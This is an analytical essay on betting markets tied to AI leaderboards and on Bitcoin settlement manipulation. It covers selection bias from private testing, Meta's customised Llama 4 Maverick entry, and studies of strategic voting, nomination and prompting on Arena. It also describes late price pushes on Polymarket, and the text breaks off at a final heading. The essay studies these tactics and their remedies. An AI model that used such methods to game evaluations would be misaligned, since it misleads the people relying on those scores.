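The rules only help people who check them against the right page. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, describes how Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours after the release of GPT-5 in early August 2025. He noticed other people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5, and he put $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be "Best AI This Month". He sold when other traders came round to his view, before the final reading.

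Arena added GPT-5 on 7 August. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that its high-reasoning version ranked first on Arena in every category. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead by 28 August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025).

Style control plausibly explains the mistake. On 26 August 2025 Arena announced that its search leaderboard would use unadjusted scores by default, because style had a different effect there. This implies adjusted scores were the default elsewhere, but Polymarket's contract used unadjusted ones. A trader could have seen GPT-5 in first place without realising that the contract depended on another version of the table.

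Tied ranks could have caused the same confusion. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave rank 1 to both Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1451 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.1, with 1446. Somebody who saw a "1" next to GPT-5 in August might have missed the "1" next to Gemini. One Kalshi user quoted by PYMNTS noticed a tie that month and could not understand why the prices were so far apart. PYMNTS said a tie would count as a "no", which is correct for *TOPAI* but not for *TOPMODEL*, where the higher score wins. It is unclear which mistake McCoy had spotted.

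### A fall of 72 points

A year later, the price of the claude-opus-5-max outcome in the August 2026 contract fell sharply. A winning contract pays $1, so traders often read its price in cents as a percentage chance. On 17 August the price had risen by about 50 points to 84 cents, but by 21:00 UTC on 19 August it was down to 28 cents. *Will claude-opus-5-max be the best AI model on August 31, 2026?*, a page on the prediction-market tracker Orrery, listed it at 17 cents early on 20 August, 72 points lower than a day before.

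The market was thin, with $994.60 in orders on offer and about $2,000 traded in 24 hours. A few hundred dollars can move the price a long way in a market that small. After roughly another $3,200 of trading in this outcome, its price on Polymarket was back at 45%.

The two new models that Arena added to the text leaderboard on 19 August, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are unlikely to explain the fall. Traders who expected either to win would have bought "Other", but its price was only about 1% when claude-opus-5-max had recovered to 45%. Traders had also shown little doubt about Anthropic. In Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August*, dated 16 August, Anthropic's chance of having the best model was 97%.

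The money seems to have moved to the same model at a different setting, since claude-opus-5-high was at 53% after the recovery. The "high" setting also led by 56% to 31% in Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?*, which opened on 21 August. That market's rules replaced the old example of a tie with one between these two settings. It is unknown whether the two settings had changed places on Arena on 19 August or one trader had sold a large holding.

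The opening prices of the August contract were even less informative. They added up to 149% before anyone had traded, yet the page's commentary credited claude-opus-5-max with "strong trader support".

### When the source changes before the check

A contract can stay open for months while the page it relies on changes. Good Judgment Open's question ran for eleven months, and in May 2025 the site added a note specifying which table would count because the leaderboard's layout had changed. Three of Kalshi's contracts on the leaderboard link to three different addresses and still give LMSYS as the source. Kalshi reduces the risk from changed links by stating that they are for convenience and not part of the binding terms.

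Polymarket may face a similar problem at the end of 2026. Its company-level contract refers to the "Rank" section of a table under the "Leaderboard" tab. Arena released a redesigned overview page on 24 September, and by 22 November the top of its text page listed "Overview", "All Leaderboards" and "Methodology". Somebody may have to decide which table the contract means.

Changes to the calculation are more serious because they can affect the order of the models. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. It corrects these votes for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and for the advantage of a model from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers in the chat. Arena was still adding older votes on 31 May, so anyone forecasting a snapshot on that date had to guess both how new votes would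 turn out and how many old ones would have been added by then.

Contracts with a fixed score threshold are also vulnerable to changes in scoring method. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* pays if a model reaches a set score at any daily check, so a change that raised all scores by a few points could trigger it without any model improving or the ranking changing.

A measure can keep its name while its definition changes. Arena's steerability score for AI agents used to count only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time got no credit. On 30 September 2026, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. A contract on this score that opened in early September would have been tied to a different measure by October. Arena planned to recalculate earlier scores with the new method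 and publish them, which would help researchers compare models over time but would not settle which definition a contract used.

A benchmark can also lose its value without changing. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A question about the highest score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year could still resolve without dispute, but the answer would be a weaker measure of coding ability than the question writer intended.

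A new version number at least makes a change to a benchmark visible. Epoch AI's page on Claude Opus 4.8 gives a score of 56% on "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)", a revised set of very hard mathematics problems. An older question about FrontierMath Tier 4 needs a rule for whether version 2 results count. The same page shows that a model's rank can fall even when its score does not change. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 4th of 189 models on Epoch AI's general capabilities index at release, and later 21st of 240.

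The model behind a name may also change. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after announcing it, because of US export controls. According to Sun Media, the model returned on 1 July with new safety filters that sometimes blocked harmless coding requests. Some experts believed its LiveBench score of 85.99 already reflected the filters. A trader who relied on June results would have been judging a different system.

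### Trading on release dates

Bets that depend on one date favor people who know a company's schedule. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* pays if a company releases a particular model to the public before a set date. A release limited to some paying customers counts, but a closed test does not. Employees who know the launch plan can be almost certain of the result.

In December 2025 a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported. This could have been luck, but a larger case looks more suspicious. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, describes 13 accounts that bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser, all opened within 40 hours of the launch. OpenAI also fired an employee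 for using confidential information on prediction markets.

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has argued that trading on inside information is useful because it gives people a financial reason to reveal what they know. Kalshi prohibits it. The rules on Solflare's page bar anyone who has important non-public information or works for the source from trading on its leaderboard contract. Arena's staff have an obvious advantage, since they may know a model's score before its release and can decide whether to add the model to the table before or after noon.

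## Picking which model is measured and pushing its score

Chance errors in a leaderboard score are as likely to help one company as another, unless a company can choose which of its scores the public sees. Companies and others may also be able to influence the votes, and a company can launch a model too late for its rivals to respond. A snapshot rule makes these tactics more tempting because everyone knows in advance which reading will count.

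### The best of many tests

Suppose a company privately tests 27 versions of a model, all equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance. If the company publishes only the highest score, it will on average be too high by

inflation = m(N) × s,

where s is the standard error of each score and m(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

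| Versions tested | m(N) | Inflation if s is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13.5 |

A standard error of 6 gives a margin of about ±12 points, slightly less than the ±13 for Arena's leader on 18 November 2026. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, and going from 27 to 50 versions adds only 1.5 points.

An extra 12 points can easily put the wrong company first. Suppose a rival submits a single model that is 5 points better than any of the 27 versions. The company would lead in 28% of readings if it had submitted only one version, compared with 85% with the best of 27.

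In practice the versions differ in quality, so testing also helps a company find the better ones. That part of the score gain is real and lasts after release.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how far companies had used this advantage on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They combined records of 2 million battles (comparisons between two models), covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that the study grew out of their experience of submitting those models.

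The public data leave out private tests, so the team collected about 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker, and the team may have undercounted companies that had no major launch in those months.

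Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, so identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference.

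The team's simulation of the gain from private testing is less convincing. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20, but testing more versions cannot lower the expected maximum.

### Unequal votes and retired models

Some companies' models also appeared far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles in a day, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

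Appearing often in Arena makes a model's score more precise but does not by itself raise it. It helps the company by showing it more of what Arena's users ask and prefer. To estimate the effect of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with another language model as judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the extra data had made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it better in general.

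Retirement rates also differed by type of model. Arena's code listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but the team found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking if users' questions change afterwards. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues drew most battles from one kind of task and later shifted to another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The withdrawn model's score still reflected the old tasks, and its old results continued to affect the others' scores. A snapshot can therefore list scores in one table for models that faced different questions.

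### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. This version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the one people could download. It fell to fifth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The presentation of its answers therefore probably explains part of its high ranking.

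A few days later, LMArena published a statement, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. It released more than 2,000 of the battles for the public to review, promised to update its policies and added the downloadable version to the site. That version came 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which was new at the time.

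Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

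A lucky score can't explain a difference of 30 places. Voters had compared a different model from the one Meta released, so more votes would only have measured the wrong model more precisely. Anyone relying on a snapshot from the day after the launch would have credited Meta with the second-best model, when the released model belonged in 32nd place.

### Arena's reply

Arena welcomed some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* but disputed six claims, summarised here in Arena's version.

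| Claim | Arena's answer |
|---|---|
| Open models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard | The share is 40.9%, because the calculation left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma |
| Private testing can add more than 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary variance. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades |
| Identical copies can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
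| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any company can test as many versions as Arena has capacity for. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI |
| Arena has an unstated policy on private testing | The policy has been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Arena data can improve performance on Arena by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard, which has no human votes |

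Arena added that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Some of these objections are sound. The current version of the study reports that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, which together come close to Arena's figure. The 112% is the relative improvement in win rate on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, and Arena is right that such a test cannot establish the same gain among human voters.

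Arena's answer about the policy is weaker. LMSYS's March 2024 rules limited the public leaderboard to models that other people could use. But Arena promised in its reply that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow companies to test several variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

The two sides agree on the facts about the identical copies. The intervals around the scores overlap, and this noise makes being able to choose between two scores valuable.

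The dispute over the size of the gain is partly about what counts as bias. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation did not separate finding a better version from picking a lucky score. Arena argued that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job and that only the luck is a problem. It then used its own data to simulate identical submissions, which produced the figure of about 11 points.

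That is plausible, since the formula above gives about 15 points for 50 versions and the November 2026 leader's ±13 margin. The 11-point effect, which Arena called minimal, is larger than the 7-point lead that Gemini 4 Carbon had at the top of the text leaderboard later that month.

### Why the inflation fades

Arena's strongest argument is that new votes wash out the selection bias. Votes cast after release played no part in choosing the winning version, so on average they pull its score back towards the true value. Suppose the private test produced n₀ votes and an inflation of b points. If n₁ fresh votes then arrive and every vote counts equally, the inflation that remains is approximately

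b × n₀ / (n₀ + n₁).

For a test with 4,000 votes and an initial inflation of 12 points, this gives the following values.

| Fresh votes | Inflation left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 points |
| 2,000 | 8 points |
| 4,000 | 6 points |
| 12,000 | 3 points |
| 36,000 | 1.2 points |

Arena's argument therefore works for a score recorded weeks after release, if enough people have voted by then. It fails on launch day, when all the votes behind the score may come from the test the company used to choose which model to release.

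A faster remedy is to rank models using only data from after their release. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that companies then cannot benefit from lucky private tests. This removes the inflation at once, but the score either appears later or starts with a wider margin of error.

Arena chose a warning label instead. It first promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the rule for the current "preliminary" label, which applies regardless of how many versions the company tested but does not specify how many fresh votes are enough to remove the label. In the example above, 2,000 fresh votes would remove only a third of the inflation if the test votes remained in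 the score.

LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed companies to test several versions. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models from 15 June and all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July. In the April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena kept the list but promised only portions of the data. Under a rule in that policy that would have applied to a case like Maverick, a company that wants a score before the general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

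Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version it tested, with no option to withdraw it, and to cap the number of private versions tested at once, for example at three. The current policy has no fixed cap and still lets companies withdraw a model during private testing. Willison, in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), suggested a footnote for the top model showing how many versions its maker had tested and how the others had scored. Readers could then estimate the inflation themselves.

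Scores can change after a model is listed. On 5 May 2026, Arena updated the score of the image model gpt-image-2 to reflect votes from its full user base, and explained that scores stabilise as more of the public uses a model. Arena did not say in the announcement whether the score had gone up or down.

### Extra copies in public

Even without private tests, a company can get several chances at a lucky score by openly submitting near-identical models. If n companies each submit one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one company submits k copies instead, its chance rises to k / (k + n − 1). With ten companies and five copies, that is 36% instead of 10%.

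Hays and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, which they treated as the models' true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding. Models with many close rivals benefited most, because a few extra points could lift them past several others. When the researchers wrote, Arena's top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time.

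The proposed remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models in advance. A model's final score is the lowest of its own measured score and the scores of the models its maker ranked above it. If a company submits two identical copies, the one it ranked first keeps its measured score and the other can't score higher, so the company gains almost nothing from the second copy.

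The method depends on companies knowing which of their models is better and reporting it honestly. A wrong ranking could keep a good model's score too low no matter how many votes the model received. Hays and colleagues therefore offer a version that ignores the company's ranking when the models' confidence intervals no longer overlap.

### Pushing the votes

Anyone with a stake in the result, including a trader, might also try to influence the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

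- Strategic voting means voting against one's real preference to help a chosen model. Even votes between two other models can help, because a model's score depends on the strength of its rivals.
- Strategic nomination means submitting copies of models that make the chosen model look better than its rivals.
- Strategic prompting means asking many questions in an area where the chosen model is strong. The votes can be completely honest.

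| Strategy | Limit in the experiment | Largest gain | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models gained more than 10 places |
| Nomination | 10 copies | 15 places | Most gains were between 1 and 7 places |
| Prompting | 10,000 prompts | 15 places | 500 prompts were enough to move some models |
| Nomination and prompting | Both limits | 45 places | 9 models gained more than 10 places |

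Fleisig and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to the fact that Arena's scoring method resembles the Borda count, an election system that gives candidates points for every candidate voters rank below them. Under that system, a candidate with no chance of winning can affect which of two stronger candidates finishes ahead. Adding a model to Arena can likewise change the order of two others.

The largest gains in rank provide little evidence about which model comes first. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down, partly because they had taken part in more battles. The easiest to move were models just below a cluster of slightly higher scores, where a few more points raise a model many places.

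Larger leaderboards are also somewhat harder to manipulate, because the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. In the experiment, gains of two or three places took about 2,000 votes, less than 2% of the total. The same share of Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes, would be around 100,000. But a new model's score is based on far fewer votes. One extra win moves a score with 3,309 votes about 19 times as far as one with 64,350, so manipulation has the most effect soon after launch.

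Earlier studies had suggested that such manipulation was possible. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, January 2025) simulated an ideal case in which the manipulator knew which models had written the answers. With 20,000 extra votes, models rose by about ten places on average if the manipulator voted in every comparison, and by four if the manipulator voted only in comparisons involving the chosen model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated a leaderboard on which a model in 129th place, with 2,443 votes, needed about 1,250 manipulated votes to climb 50 places.

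All three teams used simulations or stored votes. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not tamper with the live rankings, so it is unclear how many manipulated votes would get past Arena's filters.

Strategic voting and strategic prompting need different defences. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic voting with verified accounts and checks for voters whose choices always benefit the same model. These checks would not catch strategic prompting, because the votes may be sincere. They propose countering it by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many questions on one subject cannot dominate the score.

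To counter nomination, a site can limit the number of similar models or give more weight to wins by models that do well overall. When Fleisig and colleagues tested this weighting, the largest gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting therefore prevents extreme jumps but not smaller ones. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, which is a drawback for a contract that is already open.

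### Launching just before the check

A company can also influence a snapshot in a third way, by choosing when to launch. Launching just before the check helps most if its model is slightly worse than the leader. Suppose the new model is truly 5 points behind a leader whose score has a margin of ±4. With only 1,000 votes, the new model's margin might be about ±24, and it would appear ahead 34% of the time. With 16,000 votes and a margin of ±7, the chance falls to 11%. A company with the better model benefits from launching early, so that there are enough votes to confirm its lead.

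A late launch also leaves rivals no time to release their own improvements and other people little time to find problems. The downloadable version of Maverick, for example, did not appear on the leaderboard until several days after the launch. The score is most inflated when the company has also picked the best of many private tests.

Companies do not fully control when a score appears. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and it did not list Claude Opus 4.8 until nine days after the model's release. But private testing lets a company collect votes in advance. Arena also accepts some models before their general release, if people can use them on Arena's site and the company publicly commits to releasing them elsewhere within two weeks. A company could therefore hold first place at the check time with a model that is available only on Arena. If the company then missed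 the two-week deadline, Arena would remove the model, but a contract that ignores later corrections would already have paid out.

None of these studies documents a launch timed for a check. The closest evidence is a series of quick lead changes that Singh and colleagues describe. Google's Gemini (Exp 1114) took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini version regained the lead the next day. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 each reached the top.

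Singh and colleagues think companies could respond this quickly only because they had been testing several versions at once. Ordinary competition for publicity could explain the timing, without any contract or deadline. Still, a snapshot would have shown Google ahead on 19 November 2024, OpenAI ahead late on the 20th, and Google ahead again by the end of the 21st.

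## What changed when a market settled on an average instead of one price

The studies of vote manipulation on AI leaderboards relied on simulations and stored votes, so they don't show whether people would manipulate a real reading for money. A Polymarket contract on the price of Bitcoin gives better evidence. It settled on single readings until August 2026 and has settled on averages since. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines how people traded under each rule.

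### A bet on the next five minutes

The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. Public trading began on 12 February 2026.

At first, both prices were single readings from Chainlink, a price data service. Several data firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, and Chainlink reports the median. This protects the reading against one faulty source but not against a real change in price. If somebody buys a lot of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, traders who profit from price gaps quickly push up the price on other exchanges, and the Chainlink price rises too.

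Bitcoin's median price change over five minutes was 6.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about $53 at a price of $80,000. Because the price usually moves so little, somebody who holds "Up" contracts can try to change the result.

1. The trader buys "Up" contracts during the five minutes.
2. If Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price in the last few seconds, the trader buys Bitcoin and pushes the price above that level.
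3. The contracts pay $1 each.
4. The trader sells the Bitcoin, probably at a small loss.

The push is worthwhile if

n × Δp > C,

where n is the number of contracts, Δp is how much the push raises the chance of winning, and C is the cost of buying and reselling the Bitcoin. In the contracts with a large upward push, the suspected manipulators together held about 8,800 "Up" contracts on average, and net purchases of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds came to about $1.7 million. If buying and reselling that much Bitcoin costs 3 basis points, or $510, the push pays for itself once it raises the chance of winning by 6 percentage points.

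### Who pays for a push

In Dai and colleagues' model, a Bitcoin dealer quotes prices without knowing who is trading. Some customers know what Bitcoin is worth and others buy or sell at random, so the dealer raises the price after a purchase in case the buyer was informed. A manipulator who doesn't know Bitcoin's value can exploit this by buying just before the close. She does so only if the price has moved against her, since otherwise her contracts will pay anyway.

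The dealer knows that a late purchase may be an attempt to push up the price, and therefore raises the price less after each one. This weakens the manipulator's pushes, and she does best by taking part only some of the time. It also makes Bitcoin cheaper to buy just before the close, while the closing price becomes a worse guide to Bitcoin's value.

Ordinary holders of "Up" contracts lose even if they never trade with the manipulator. An ordinary late purchase would sometimes raise the price back to its starting level without her, but the dealer now responds less to that purchase, so the price stays just below. In the model's worked example, these holders pay 50 cents for a contract with only a 47% chance of paying out.

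### The last ten seconds

To look for pushes in practice, Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance between 12 February and 8 April 2026 with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket had any contracts of this kind. They divided the day into five-minute periods and each period into ten-second intervals. Their main measure was net order flow, the difference between the value of aggressive buying and selling. Net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the period, was 50% higher after the launch than before it, and price movements, measured the same way, were 15% larger.

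Something else could have changed around the same time, so comparing contracts within 2026 is more informative. In about 6% of them, "Up" still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. A push is most likely to decide the result in these close contracts, and the late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in them as in the others.

About a quarter of the final price movement also reversed within ten seconds in the close contests, compared with a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal in 2025. A price change caused by real news should last, so the reversal suggests that some of the late trading had nothing to do with Bitcoin's value. But most of the movement did not reverse in those ten seconds, and news or ordinary trading probably accounts for part of it.

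### How often a late push changed the winner

Dai and colleagues then picked out the contracts most likely to contain a push. For each contract, they divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same five minutes. They labelled the top tenth "manipulated", which was 1,613 of 16,073 contracts, all with a ratio of at least 16. The measure does not use the result or the Polymarket price.

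The table shows how often the less likely side won when the late flow was in its favour.

| Price of the favourite ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins after a large push in its favour | Underdog wins in other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

The last row is the most striking because a push against the favourite overturned about one in three results that traders had considered almost certain. The row covers 304 contracts, so chance can't explain the difference from 1%.

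The table is weaker evidence of intent, because a large late purchase can change the winner whether the buyer holds a contract, has just read some news or is closing an unrelated position. The case for deliberate manipulation depends on the other evidence, mainly the reversals and the concentration of late trading in close contests.

### The 821 wallets

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can calculate each wallet's profit (a wallet is an account identified by a code instead of a name). Dai and colleagues classified a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the "manipulated" contracts and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met both conditions. They gained $8.2 million in those contracts, before fees, and roughly broke even in the rest. Market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million,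 and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

These amounts are less certain than the changes in order flow because the method selects wallets that made money, and among so many wallets, some would have made $2,000 by luck. Lucky winners in one set of contracts would also tend to do no better than average in the rest, so breaking even there does not prove that the wallets' owners were manipulating the price. The public record also does not connect the wallets with the purchases on Binance. With other thresholds for the number of contracts and the profit, the total gain ranged from $4.1 million to $10.0 million.

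The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "Up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset this risk by buying Bitcoin. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation for three reasons.

- When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so there is little to hedge. Yet pushes overturned many results of this kind.
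- Market makers built up their positions steadily over the five minutes, whereas nearly all the net Bitcoin buying came at the end.
- The market makers' combined position was about 1,350 contracts, which could lose them at most about $1,400. Nobody needs $1.7 million of Bitcoin to cover that.

The difference in size is the most convincing of these, because it also rules out the explanation that market makers waited until the last moment to hedge.

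### When manipulators make prices better

Economists had not worried much about manipulation in prediction markets. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants to move the market's price towards a target, for example to influence a policy decision. If the other traders don't know the target, they correct for the manipulator's average bias, so that bias has no effect on prices. Their remaining uncertainty about the target makes informed trading more profitable, which can make prices more accurate on average. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades are unrelated to an asset's value and attract better-informed people hoping to profit from them.

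Experiments give this view some support. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its market price alone. The prices significantly improved their forecasts. Traders with a stake in what the outsiders believed tried to manipulate prices. In other experiments, though, well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation misled forecasters.

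The argument depends on the manipulator being unable to change the result. If somebody pushes the price of "Up" to 70 cents when its true chance is 50%, an informed trader can sell at 70 cents and expect to make 20 cents per contract. A push at settlement removes this reward because it changes what the contract pays. Somebody who bought "Down" at 92 cents because Bitcoin was well below its starting price lost the whole 92 cents if a push succeeded, even if Bitcoin's price fell back a few seconds after the contract settled.

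AI contracts allow both kinds of manipulation. A trader can buy a company's contract to make the company look like the favourite, which is the kind Hanson and Oprea studied, and other traders can profit by correcting the price. Someone can also vote dishonestly on Arena to raise the company's score, which changes the result itself.

### Would a longer contract help?

A longer contract gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so fewer contests are close at the end. In the model of Dai and colleagues, a push can change the winner only if earlier purchases and sales are almost in balance. For an even number n of earlier trades, the probability of an exact balance is

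C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²) / 4)^(n/2),

where π is the chance that a trader is informed, and C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of purchases and sales. If π is 0.3, the probability is 46% after two trades, 15% after ten and 3.5% after thirty. The manipulator can still move the price, but it is rarely worth doing.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, launched in October 2025, ends at every third five-minute mark. Dai and colleagues compared those marks with the other five-minute marks, before and after the launch, to account for trading that ordinarily clusters on the quarter-hour. The contract added only about 7% to net order flow in the last ten seconds, had no detectable effect on the size of price movements, and caused no extra reversal. It was the most heavily traded contract of its type at the time, so the small effect was not due to a lack of money at stake.

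But this result predates the five-minute contract. In spring 2026, when both contracts were running, the late jump in order flow was about three times as large if the fifteen-minute contract was still close, even when the five-minute contract ending at the same moment was not. This suggests, from only 132 cases, that traders also pushed the longer contract once they were active in the shorter one. A longer contract makes close finishes rarer but does not protect those that still occur from this kind of trading.

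Making contracts longer probably helps even less when they are about AI leaderboards. Many of these contracts already run for weeks or months, and the top models are often still only a few points apart at the end.

### The switch to an average

Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) records the switch on 7 August 2026 to a time-weighted average price, which counts every moment in a fixed period equally. Five-minute contracts used a 30-second average for the first week and have used a 60-second average since 14 August. The starting price is now an average as well.

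Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule, leaving out the week in between. They kept the threshold of 16 for a large push.

| Measure | One price, 20 May to 6 August | 60-second average, 14 August to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Extra net order flow in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Late jump in order flow, close contests compared with others | 3.3 times | No clear difference |
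| Contracts with a large push | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Underdog wins against a favourite at 90 cents or more, after a large push in its favour | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Underdog wins against such a favourite in other contracts | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gains of earlier manipulators in contracts with a large push | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

For the second period, they identified close contests and favourites 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging begins.

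The fall in profits from $7.4 million to $8,000 exaggerates the effect of the switch. The 921 wallets were chosen because they made money before August, and the lucky ones would have done worse afterwards under any rule. Only 323 of them were still trading in the second period. The drop in successful pushes doesn't have this problem, because those contracts weren't chosen by profit. But part of that drop is automatic, since the last ten seconds now make up only a sixth of the average. Late trading was also no longer concentrated in close contests, which is the clearest sign that people stopped pushing.

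No comparison group kept the old rule, and Polymarket made other changes around this time. On 17 August it cut the delay on some crypto orders from 250 to 50 milliseconds, then raised it to 150 on 4 September. Such small changes are unlikely to explain why a ten-second pattern on another exchange disappeared. The amount traded per contract also fell by more than a third, which reduced the possible gain from pushing the price, though the new rule may have driven some traders away.

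Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute. Some order flow moved to earlier in the minute, but it was not concentrated in close contests. In the 10% of contracts with the largest net flow over the minute, underdogs won more often than usual, but the winning wallets together made about $5,700 per contract, almost the same as the $5,600 in other contracts. Dai and colleagues therefore found little evidence that manipulation had continued in a different form.

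### How much a push moves an average

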